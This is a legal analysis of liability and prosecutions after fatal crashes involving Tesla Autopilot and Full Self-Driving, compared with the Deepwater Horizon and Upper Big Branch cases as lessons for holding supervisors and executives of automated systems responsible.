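Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to monitor its car, while Tesla's customers monitor their own cars and decide when and where to switch on the automation. Tesla is the developer, and the driver is both the human monitor and, in effect, the deployer.

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. The company's more advanced system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Both are only level 2 driver assistance, despite their names. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes believed to involve driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

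Three fatal crashes led to quite different legal proceedings.

| | Key Largo, Florida | Gardena, California | Katy, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 April 2019 | 29 December 2019 | 19 June 2026 |
| Driver | George McGee | Kevin Aziz Riad | Michael David Butler |
| System in use | Autopilot | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| Speed | 62 mph | 74 mph | Over 70 mph |
| People killed | Naibel Benavides Leon | Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez | Martha Avila |
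| Case against the driver | Civil claim, settled | Manslaughter conviction | Manslaughter charge |
| Case against Tesla | Civil verdict of $243 million, under appeal | Civil claims by both families | Civil claim by the family |

### The two prosecutions

Aziz Riad was at the wheel of a Model S that left a freeway, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. According to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*, this was believed to be the first US felony case against a driver using partial automation. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to probation in June 2023, and he later had to pay about $23,000 in restitution.

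Because of the plea, no trial jury considered whether Autopilot made Aziz Riad less blameworthy. The sentencing hearings ended the same week that Tesla recalled more than two million cars to improve the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention. Donald Slavik, a lawyer for one of the families, said the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it limited Autopilot to controlled-access highways, but the recall did not impose that limit.

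In the Katy case, Butler told police that he was making a food delivery in Full Self-Driving mode, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". His Model 3 went straight through a junction where the road ended and into the house where Avila, 76, was at home. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, found that Butler had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, on a road with a 30 mph speed limit. He did not brake in the last minute before the crash, according to the arrest affidavit. Prosecutors charged him on 1 July 2026, and a court set bail at $150,000 and barred him from driving.

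The pedal data make it hard to argue that the software drove the car into the house, but they don't prove manslaughter. In Texas that crime requires recklessness, so prosecutors must show that Butler was aware of the danger. A driver who floors the accelerator on a residential street while choosing a song might well be reckless, but one who faints without warning with a foot on the pedal is not. If Butler lost consciousness, prosecutors would need evidence of an earlier reckless choice, such as continuing to drive when he felt himself falling asleep. He denied having felt ill, and police found no alcohol or common street drugs in his system. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

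### What the Benavides jury had to decide

McGee was driving about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was trying to book a flight by phone with American Airlines when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. His Model S went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died. Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her, survived with serious injuries.

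According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to trial, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm about any of them and did not brake.

Angulo and the representative of Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla. At trial, they argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively in three ways:

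- It worked on roads it was not built for. Tesla's manual told owners to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road.
- It did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla judged attention mainly by whether it could detect hands on the steering wheel, rather than by watching the driver with a camera.
- Its emergency braking responded only to hazards in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was off the road.

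They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately about these limits. Tesla could point to pages of warnings in the manual and a message on the screen each time a driver started automatic steering, but the plaintiffs could cite its other public statements. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said in 2016 that the car's radar would detect anything large or metallic and start braking.

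McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also said he had believed Autopilot would stop for a parked car. There was no evidence that he had seen the company video, and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase.

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving out that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under both tests, courts judge the car by what was technically possible when Tesla made it.

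The case on driver attention seems the strongest of the three. If McGee ignored enough warnings, Autopilot shut off in what Tesla called a strikeout. He could get it back by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the fatal trip, and was one warning away from another when he crashed. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and McGee might indeed have driven just as badly without Autopilot. But Tesla already had the lockout in 2019 and could have lengthened it without a new sensor.

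### Tesla's defence

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Autopilot would otherwise have held the car to 45 mph on that road. The company said that no car on sale anywhere in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so holding manufacturers liable for those few would discourage them from offering such features.

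Much of the evidence supported the first part of this. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away at 62 mph. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. One of them, the robotics professor Mary Cummings, thought McGee had relied on the car to make up for his inattention, but acknowledged that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

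McGee's bad driving was not enough to clear Tesla if the company could foresee it. Tesla had recorded each of McGee's strikeouts without retraining him or significantly restricting his use of the system. The NTSB's 2017 recommendations on driver attention also asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name encouraged them to trust it too much. It noted that other manufacturers generally used more cautious words, such as "assist". These findings came after the crash, so they are better evidence that the design was defective than that Tesla knew it was.

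Tesla's claim that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash is most persuasive about emergency braking. Its supporters point out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. The claim is less persuasive about restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, because the software already applied a lower speed limit off the highway and so could distinguish between types of road.

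### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the Expert Institute. The judge then multiplied each amount by Tesla's share.

| Loss | Jury's valuation | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
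| Benavides Leon's parents, first award | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides Leon's parents, second award | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The remaining 67 percent, $86.43 million, was McGee's share, and Tesla does not have to pay it. The plaintiffs cannot collect it from McGee either, because they had already settled with him for an undisclosed amount. He was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury still had to decide his share to work out Tesla's.

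The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. These are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate, so the judge did not reduce them to 33 percent. Tesla therefore owes $42.57 million plus $200 million, or $242.57 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had been willing to settle for $60 million but that Tesla refused.

It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67 percent of the fault would recover nothing. If McGee had been hurt and had lost $10 million, he would have recovered $3.3 million from Tesla in a state that simply reduces damages by the claimant's share of fault. In most states he would have recovered nothing, even though the design and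 Tesla's share of the fault were the same.

### The fight over punitive damages

In its motion, Tesla quotes Florida's standard for punishing a manufacturer, which requires a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". The plaintiffs have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is more than the usual civil standard but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. By that standard, the $200 million award implies that Tesla's conduct was about as culpable as a serious crime. The award isn't a criminal conviction, but it is the closest any of these three cases has come to a judgment on the company's mental state.

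Tesla argues its conduct was far less serious than this. It says it met industry standards, kept improving the system and introduced the strikeout rule in 2016 to deter misuse. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, rejected the motion in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, several organisations filed briefs supporting Tesla.

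*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which trade groups for insurers and online businesses joined, argues that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving can kill. It calls large verdicts like this one an "innovation tax" because a company that adds one safety feature may then have to pay for not adding more. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the punitive damages and stresses that the jury blamed McGee for most of the accident. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

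The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, says Tesla put Autopilot on the road before it was safe. The Marquette commentary calls the verdict a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory, though it accepts that the award may not survive the appeal. Electrek, a trade site sharply critical of Tesla, argues that the company has oversold its technology for a decade and that punitive damages finally make it pay for doing so.

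The innovation argument has some force, because if driver assistance saves lives overall, verdicts that push it off the market could lead to more deaths. But a manufacturer can respond to a verdict like this by lengthening the lockout or choosing a name that implies less automation, and either change would take little away from attentive drivers. The argument is stronger against a rule that makes manufacturers pay for every crash than against one that penalises them for supervising drivers poorly.

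Tesla may have a better chance of reducing the award than of eliminating it. Florida law normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded" to each claimant. The punitive award is below the cap if the base is the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which gives $387 million, but above it if the base is Tesla's share, which gives $127.71 million. Tesla says the smaller base must be right, because otherwise a defendant who was 1 percent responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. The smaller base also has an odd result, because the more recklessly the driver behaves, the less a court can punish the manufacturer for the same design.

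Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of the compensatory damages awarded against it. If the compensatory award stands, the possible outcomes differ widely.

| Decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the award unchanged | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap at three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
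| Limit to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Remove entirely | $0 | $42.57 million |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A Florida Senate bill would have limited manufacturers' liability for these systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Why guilt has no percentages

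The jury could split responsibility between McGee and Tesla because it was dividing damages, which a criminal jury does not do. If Florida had prosecuted both for manslaughter, the jury would have had to consider the case against each separately, and could have convicted both, one or neither.

The civil percentages would not have settled whether either party was criminally guilty, because they compare one party's fault with the other's without measuring how bad either was. Two slightly careless parties might split the fault 67 to 33, and so might two grossly reckless ones. McGee's 67 percent therefore doesn't make him a criminal, and Tesla's 33 percent would not be a defence if its contribution to the death was significant. A criminal court can consider a defendant's degree of blame at sentencing, but only after deciding guilt.

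Civil and criminal cases also give the parties different reasons to investigate each other. In the civil case, each percentage point of fault that Tesla moved onto McGee saved it $1.29 million. The plaintiffs had the opposite incentive, so the two sides together examined both the driver and the company in detail. A prosecutor with a strong case against a driver gains little in that case by proving that the developer was also at fault. The driver's lawyer may want to prove it, but a driver who pleads guilty or no contest gives up the chance to do so at trial. This may partly explain why the Gardena prosecution produced much less public evidence about Autopilot than the Key Largo lawsuit did.

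### Who controlled what

In an older car, investigators can usually assume that the person in the driving seat was controlling it. With driver assistance, a person and a computer can control different functions at the same time. McGee controlled his car's speed with the accelerator while some Autopilot features stayed on. The two sides disputed which features those were and whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Establishing that the system was "engaged" therefore does not show which functions it controlled. The NTSB describes the Katy system as engaged as well, although Butler had overridden it.

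Witnesses can rarely resolve this. A driver who was looking down may not know what the car was doing, and a driver facing prison has a reason to blame the car. The car's records can show when the driver pressed a pedal, what the sensors detected and which warnings sounded, but not why the driver pressed the pedal.

Tesla often has these records before anyone else. Days after the Katy crash, its software vice president, Ashok Elluswamy, said on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100 percent and kept it pressed after the impact, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Butler had not yet been charged. The NTSB's preliminary report confirmed his main point three weeks later, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

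In the Key Largo case, the data helped the plaintiffs, but they struggled to get them. Cummings told Bloomberg's podcast *Elon, Inc.* that Tesla had deleted the crash data and that the plaintiffs' forensic specialist had recovered them. Tesla denied a cover-up and said in its August 2025 motion that the court had found no bad faith. But Electrek reported that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations because the company had told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist.

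This dispute could still help Tesla on appeal. The judge had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, because nothing the company did after the crash could have caused it. Yet Cummings said in the same interview that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. Tesla attached the transcript to its motion. Her opinion supports Tesla's complaint that the jurors punished it for its handling of the data, though it isn't evidence of what they were thinking.

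Outsiders have even less information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three further US deaths in federal filings that reported one of the systems as engaged, but the public versions were redacted. A defendant in Butler's position needs the full record as much as the prosecution does. If only the manufacturer can read it easily, a company that might share the blame controls much of the evidence about who was at fault.

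### How people divide blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver that could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants knew exactly what each driver had done.

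In some versions, only one of the two made a mistake, such as when the second driver wrongly took over from a main driver who was steering safely. Participants mostly blamed whichever had erred, human or machine. In other versions, both made mistakes because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. Participants then blamed the machine less than the person, whichever was the main driver.

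Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that legislators might have to set safety rules instead. The Key Largo verdict fits their result in that the jury blamed McGee twice as much as Tesla. But McGee's conduct may simply have been worse, and a single verdict isn't enough to distinguish that from bias. The $200 million award also suggests that jurors who put most of the blame on the driver can still be severe with the company after hearing weeks of evidence about its decisions, whereas participants in the experiments read only short descriptions.

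In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert, Bruijnes and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for the way automation reduces a driver's ability to take over in time. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer.

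That finding should worry a driver facing trial more than Awad's does. A criminal jury doesn't divide blame between driver and machine, so a tendency to blame the machine less need not affect its verdict on the driver. But the jury does have to decide what it could reasonably expect of the driver. If jurors accept that automation makes people worse at taking over but ignore this when judging the driver, expert evidence about automation complacency may help the defence less than its lawyers hope.

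## Deepwater Horizon and Upper Big Branch: prosecuting supervisors and executives

Two supervisors on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon noticed a warning sign, discussed it at length with colleagues and decided that it was harmless, unlike the drivers in Tempe and Key Largo, who missed a hazard because they were looking elsewhere. A few hours later, on 20 April 2010, oil and gas blew out of the well and the explosions killed 11 men. US prosecutors charged both supervisors with manslaughter. Neither was convicted of it, although their employer, BP, pleaded guilty over all 11 deaths on the basis of their mistake.

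Fifteen days earlier, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia had killed 29 miners. Prosecutors in that case started with junior staff and worked up to the chief executive. Neither disaster involved AI, but together they show what prosecutors need to prosecute people more senior than those on site.

### Two gauges that disagreed

BP had chartered the rig from its owner, Transocean, whose crew did most of the drilling. The most senior BP employees on board were two "well site leaders", Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, who each worked a 12-hour shift. BP was in effect the deployer, and the well site leaders were its human monitors.

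That day the crew was preparing to leave the well so that another vessel could come later for the oil. They had pumped cement to the bottom to seal out oil and gas. The weight of the drilling mud was also holding the oil and gas down, but the crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater. If the cement had failed, the oil and gas could then rise.

A negative pressure test checks the cement first. The crew lowers the pressure in the well, lets fluid out of the drill pipe until its gauge reads zero, then closes the pipe and watches the gauge. The reading stays at zero if the cement is sound and climbs if something is leaking into the well. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reconstructs the readings the crew saw, in pounds per square inch (psi).

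| Approximate time | What the crew did | Drill pipe pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4:58 pm | Tried to reach zero, got no lower than 260 psi, closed the pipe | Rose to 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 pm | Tightened a leaking seal, reached zero, closed the pipe | Rose to 773 psi before the crew released it |
| 5:53 pm | Released the pressure through a second pipe, the kill line | Rose to 1,400 psi |
| From 6:40 pm | Brought the kill line to zero and watched it for 30 minutes | Stayed at 1,400 psi, while the kill line stayed at zero |

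The kill line and the drill pipe led into the same well, so their gauges should have shown the same pressure. The 1,400 psi was roughly what the crew would have seen with no cement in the well. Something had probably blocked the kill line, possibly the thick fluid that BP had used to keep the mud and seawater apart. BP had made the fluid from leftover materials to avoid disposing of them as hazardous waste, and the commission's lawyers found no sign that anyone had tested such a mixture for this purpose.

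According to BP's interview notes and a BP trainee's testimony, an experienced Transocean drilling supervisor, Jason Anderson, blamed the 1,400 psi reading on a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above a rubber seal pressed down on it and passed pressure into the well. Anderson reportedly said this happened all the time. Every industry expert the commission's lawyers asked said there was no such effect, and that releasing the fluid would have removed any such effect anyway. Vidrine kept talking about the reading for so long that the crew found it funny, but he eventually accepted the test. Anderson died in the explosion, and Transocean disputes this account, which comes entirely from BP employees.

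Neither well site leader seems to have called BP's engineers on shore for advice. When one of the engineers rang shortly before 9 pm to ask how work was going, Vidrine mentioned a problem with the test but said they had resolved it. The well site leaders had not calculated in advance what readings to expect. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and Transocean acknowledged that it did not train its crews to interpret the results.

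Someone supervising an AI system could easily end up in the same position. Suppose one sensor on a yard truck at the depot detects an object in the lane and another detects nothing. A colleague with ten years' experience says the first sensor is always picking up reflections, and the monitor, who has not been trained to handle conflicting readings, lets the truck go. The readings look ambiguous to the monitor, but an engineer would treat the disagreement as a reason to stop.

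The commission's lawyers denied that the rig's readings were ambiguous. They thought the crew had assumed from the start that the cement was sound, and had kept running tests and proposing explanations until the crew members convinced themselves it was. The crew was paying attention, so this was not automation complacency. A camera that checked whether Vidrine was watching the gauges would have made no difference, but a rule that conflicting gauges mean a failed test might have saved the rig.

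### The charges against Kaluza and Vidrine

In November 2012, prosecutors announced a 23-count indictment against the two men.

| Charge | Fault required | Maximum prison term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman's manslaughter, 11 counts each | Any negligence | 10 years per count | Trial judge dismissed the counts; the Fifth Circuit agreed in March 2015 |
| Involuntary manslaughter, 11 counts each | Wanton or reckless disregard for life | 8 years per count | Prosecutors dropped the counts in December 2015 |
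| Polluting the Gulf, one count each | Negligence | 1 year | Vidrine pleaded guilty; a jury acquitted Kaluza |

Seaman's manslaughter was the easiest homicide charge to prove because, unlike ordinary manslaughter, it doesn't require a gross departure from proper care. Congress created the offence in 1838, when steamboat boilers were regularly exploding. It covers every "captain, engineer, pilot, or other person employed" on a vessel. Prosecutors thought this plainly included the two men, since they worked on a floating rig.

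Higginbotham (2015) disagreed in his opinion for the federal appeals court, *United States of America v. Robert Kaluza; Donald Vidrine*. He reasoned that if "other person" covered everyone on board, Congress had no need to list captains, engineers and pilots. He therefore read the phrase to mean someone with a similar job, involved in the vessel's marine operations, maintenance or navigation. He pointed out that one of the government's alternative definitions would have covered a nanny. Kaluza and Vidrine supervised the drilling and had nothing to do with the rig's travel, so the statute did not apply to them.

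The result is odd, since drilling was the rig's most dangerous activity, but it is defensible because courts interpret criminal statutes narrowly to give people fair warning. The same difficulty could arise with automation. If a statute punishes a careless "driver", a court will have to decide whether that word includes someone supervising twenty cars from a control room.

The offence is still a serious threat to people in the listed jobs. In March 2026, *USA v. Boylan* (Owens and Koh, 2026) upheld the seaman's manslaughter conviction of Jerry Boylan, captain of the boat Conception, over a fire on board that killed 34 people.

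The same statute gives executives more protection. When a corporation owns or charters the vessel, an executive officer in charge of its operation is guilty only if he or she "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the neglect. A captain can therefore go to prison for ordinary carelessness, while an executive who carelessly sends out a ship with too few crew cannot. Because Congress set this higher standard for executives, charges under the law tend to stop at the people on board.

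Only the involuntary manslaughter charges against the BP supervisors remained, and prosecutors dropped those too. The Justice Department told Bloomberg (*Deepwater Horizon Well Site Leader Pleads Guilty*, 2015) that witnesses had testified several times in civil trials since the indictment and that "the factual landscape has changed". David Uhlmann, a former head of the department's environmental crimes section, told AP (*Manslaughter Charges Dropped for BP Supervisors in Oil Spill*, 2015) that prosecutors would have found recklessness extremely difficult to prove.

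The bladder effect helps explain why. Vidrine admitted in his plea that he had known of abnormal readings that might mean oil and gas were entering the well, which sounds close to recklessness. But rig workers had testified that the readings troubled him and that he accepted other people's explanations. Someone who sincerely believes a bad explanation may be negligent, or even grossly negligent, without consciously risking anyone's life.

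The recommended sentence in Vidrine's plea deal was ten months' probation, 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution. Kaluza went to trial on the pollution count in February 2016. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case*, his lawyer told the jury that Kaluza had finished his shift and was not the one who misread the test, and other rig workers supported this. The jury acquitted him in under two hours. But the commission's lawyers had said that Kaluza took part in the discussion of the 1,400 psi and defended the bladder effect in an email after the blowout, though Vidrine apparently made the final decision. The mid-test shift change made it harder to hold Kaluza responsible for the result.

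### BP pleads guilty

BP agreed to plead guilty on the day prosecutors announced the charges against the two men. It admitted 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, two environmental misdemeanours and obstructing Congress by understating the size of the spill. The Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter* records BP's admission that Kaluza and Vidrine had negligently caused the deaths. BP said that 13 of the 14 charges were based on the negligent misinterpretation of the pressure test.

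So BP was convicted of 11 deaths based on the conduct of two employees, though no court convicted either of them of any of the deaths. These outcomes are legally consistent because respondeat superior requires that an employee committed the wrong on the job, not that a court convicted the employee of it. BP pleaded guilty, so no jury tested the evidence against it. A guilty plea binds only the defendant who enters it, so Kaluza could still deny the negligence that BP conceded, and the jury in his case had to decide on the evidence it heard.

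Under the Fifth Circuit's decision, the two men's conduct was not seaman's manslaughter, but that does not necessarily conflict with BP's guilty plea, entered more than two years earlier. The statute has a separate clause for owners and charterers, which covers deaths caused by their "neglect" and doesn't depend on anyone having a sailor's job. BP had chartered the rig, so it could be guilty under that clause through the neglect of employees who were not covered by the clause for crew.

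BP and its employees also had different incentives. BP faced enormous civil claims, and regulators could bar it from federal contracts and drilling leases. It could pay a fine, but Kaluza and Vidrine risked years in prison, so they had strong reason to fight the charges. Prosecutors also wanted the certainty of a settlement with BP. The Justice Department and BP's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013) warned that, without a deal, a court might have capped BP's fines at $8.19 million.

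BP instead agreed to pay $4 billion, a record at the time, but very little of it was for the deaths.

| Part of the criminal settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fines for 11 deaths | $5.5 million |
| Fine for obstructing Congress | $0.5 million |
| Fine for killing migratory birds | $100 million |
| Fine for discharging oil | $1,150 million |
| Payments for restoration and research | $2,744 million |

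BP paid the statutory maximum of $500,000 for each of the 11 men killed. The environmental fines could go much higher because federal law permits fines of up to twice the financial loss from an offence. Courts do not count grief or suffering as financial loss. If the men had died without an oil spill, BP's punishment might have been trivial for a company of its size. A company convicted of federal manslaughter over an automated system that killed one person and did little damage to property would face the same limit.

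The charges also did not match what prosecutors said about BP. Lanny Breuer, who led the department's criminal division, blamed "BP's culture of privileging profit over prudence", but the manslaughter counts concerned two men's reading of one test. The commission's lawyers traced all the technical failures to management, and Uhlmann argued that the responsibility lay with the senior managers who created a culture of risk-taking. In 2014 the judge in the main civil case found BP grossly negligent. But a named employee's mistake is much easier to prove beyond reasonable doubt than a culture, and it was enough for the plea. As a result, even BP's own conviction rested on the two supervisors being at fault for the deaths.

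Transocean, whose crew had apparently argued that the bladder effect explained the pressure readings, pleaded guilty to one pollution offence and paid $400 million. Prosecutors did not charge it with manslaughter.

### Upper Big Branch: starting at the mine

Massey Energy owned Upper Big Branch through a subsidiary, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, was well known for involving himself in the details of production. Prosecutors took more than four years to charge him. They first convicted the mine's head of security, Hughie Stover, of lying to investigators and trying to get rid of documents. In 2012 the mine's superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct federal safety regulators. He admitted helping to warn miners underground when inspectors arrived and having a methane monitor rewired so that a cutting machine could keep running. David Hughart, who had run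 a different Massey subsidiary, then pleaded guilty to similar conduct and told the court that Massey's chief executive was involved in warning mines about inspections.

Prosecutors usually build a case against executives by first charging a junior employee with something they can easily prove. They offer a lighter sentence in return for testimony about who gave the orders, then repeat the process one level higher. Because the witness benefits from blaming the boss, prosecutors need documents to back up the testimony.

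The method suited Massey because the offences had gone on for years and many people had taken part. Kaluza and Vidrine made one bad judgement in one evening, and there is no evidence that anyone above them told them to accept the 1,400 psi. They could have testified about pressure to save time and poor training, but not about a criminal order from a superior.

Prosecutors dealt with the company separately. Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey in 2011, signed a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would not charge the company if it paid and made reforms. Alpha committed about $209 million, including money for safety improvements and the victims' families. The agreement did not protect individuals, so prosecutors could still pursue Blankenship.

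### What tied the chief executive to the violations

Prosecutors had to show that Blankenship knew what was happening at the mine and chose to let it continue, because he had not personally skipped an inspection or let coal dust build up. Federal inspectors had repeatedly cited the mine, often for poor ventilation and accumulations of combustible material. Kristina Wilson notes in a summary of the appeal for the *Wake Forest Law Review* that he learned of the violations daily. Jurors also heard evidence that he ignored many of them and reduced the mine's safety staff before the explosion, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Criminal Conviction For “Reckless Disregard” of Mine Safety Laws*. He received production figures every half hour. The jury also heard one of the telephone calls he had recorded, in which he wondered whether Massey would blow itself up if there were no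 federal inspectors.

The documents were probably more useful to the prosecution than the testimony of subordinates. Chris Blanchard, who ran the subsidiary that operated the mine, testified for the government under an immunity agreement, but he gave the defence useful answers under cross-examination.

The case against Blankenship was about a conspiracy to violate safety standards, not direct responsibility for the explosion, as Aird & Berlis' *Former Massey Energy Company CEO Sentenced To One Year in Prison* (2016) points out. Prosecutors did not charge him with homicide, so they didn't have to prove that any particular violation killed anyone. They also charged him with felonies over what he had told investors and regulators about Massey's safety record.

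In December 2015, the jury acquitted Blankenship of the felonies and convicted him of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour. Judge Irene Berger imposed the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors had complained about how short the maximum prison term was, according to Good Morning America (2016). The same report quotes a federal finding that with basic safety measures in place "there would have been no loss of life".

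Blankenship's subordinates received longer sentences than he did: 21 months for May, three years for Stover and 42 months for Hughart. The sentences differed because of the crimes charged, not because judges thought them worse than Blankenship. The subordinates had concealed violations by lying to investigators or obstructing regulators, which are felonies. Blankenship was convicted of conspiring to break the safety rules themselves, which was punishable by at most a year in prison.

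Blankenship's appeal was largely about the meaning of "willfully". The *Blankenship Appeal Brief* argued that the judge's instructions had let jurors convict him without finding that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Wynn (2017), writing for the Fourth Circuit, affirmed the conviction. The court held that reckless disregard of whether a violation would result was enough to show willfulness, as Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2017) summarises. In a later appeal, Blankenship relied on documents that the government should have given him before trial, but his conviction stood.

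The ruling on recklessness matters because executives rarely order anyone to break a safety rule. They are more likely to receive a list of violations, set a production target that leaves no time to fix them, and cut the budget. A legal standard that required proof of an order would not cover most of this conduct.

The closest equivalent in AI might be a robotaxi executive who gets a daily count of near misses and then halves the number of people monitoring the cars. The company's documents could look much like Massey's, but a near miss is not in itself a violation. Each citation at Upper Big Branch recorded an inspector's finding that the mine had broken a mandatory standard, and willfully breaking those standards was already a crime. Without binding safety standards for the AI system, prosecutors would have to rely on homicide law and prove that the executive's decision caused a particular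 death.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which applies to some US offences, an executive is guilty if the company committed the offence and the executive had the authority to prevent or correct it but failed to do so. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive knew about the offence.

The defendant in the leading case, *United States v. Park* (1975), was John Park, president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park about them, and found more when they returned. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted and could not have done anything more constructive. But he had received a similar letter about the company's Philadelphia warehouse, so he had reason to doubt that delegation was working. The jury convicted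 him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that the food and drug law imposes a duty to seek out violations and to put in place measures to prevent them.

The doctrine does not make executives guilty merely because of their job titles, and they can argue in defence that preventing the violation was impossible. More importantly, it applies only to offences that do not require guilty knowledge, or where the statute names responsible officers. These are mainly regulatory offences, often with light penalties, although in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg executives whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. The doctrine does not make an executive guilty of homicide when someone dies. Prosecutors in Blankenship's case could not have used it to avoid proving willfulness, because the offence itself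 required willfulness.

Prosecutors use the responsible corporate officer doctrine sparingly. The federal water pollution law under which they charged Kaluza and Vidrine expressly covers responsible corporate officers and allows a misdemeanour conviction for negligence. Yet they charged no senior BP executive over the spill itself.

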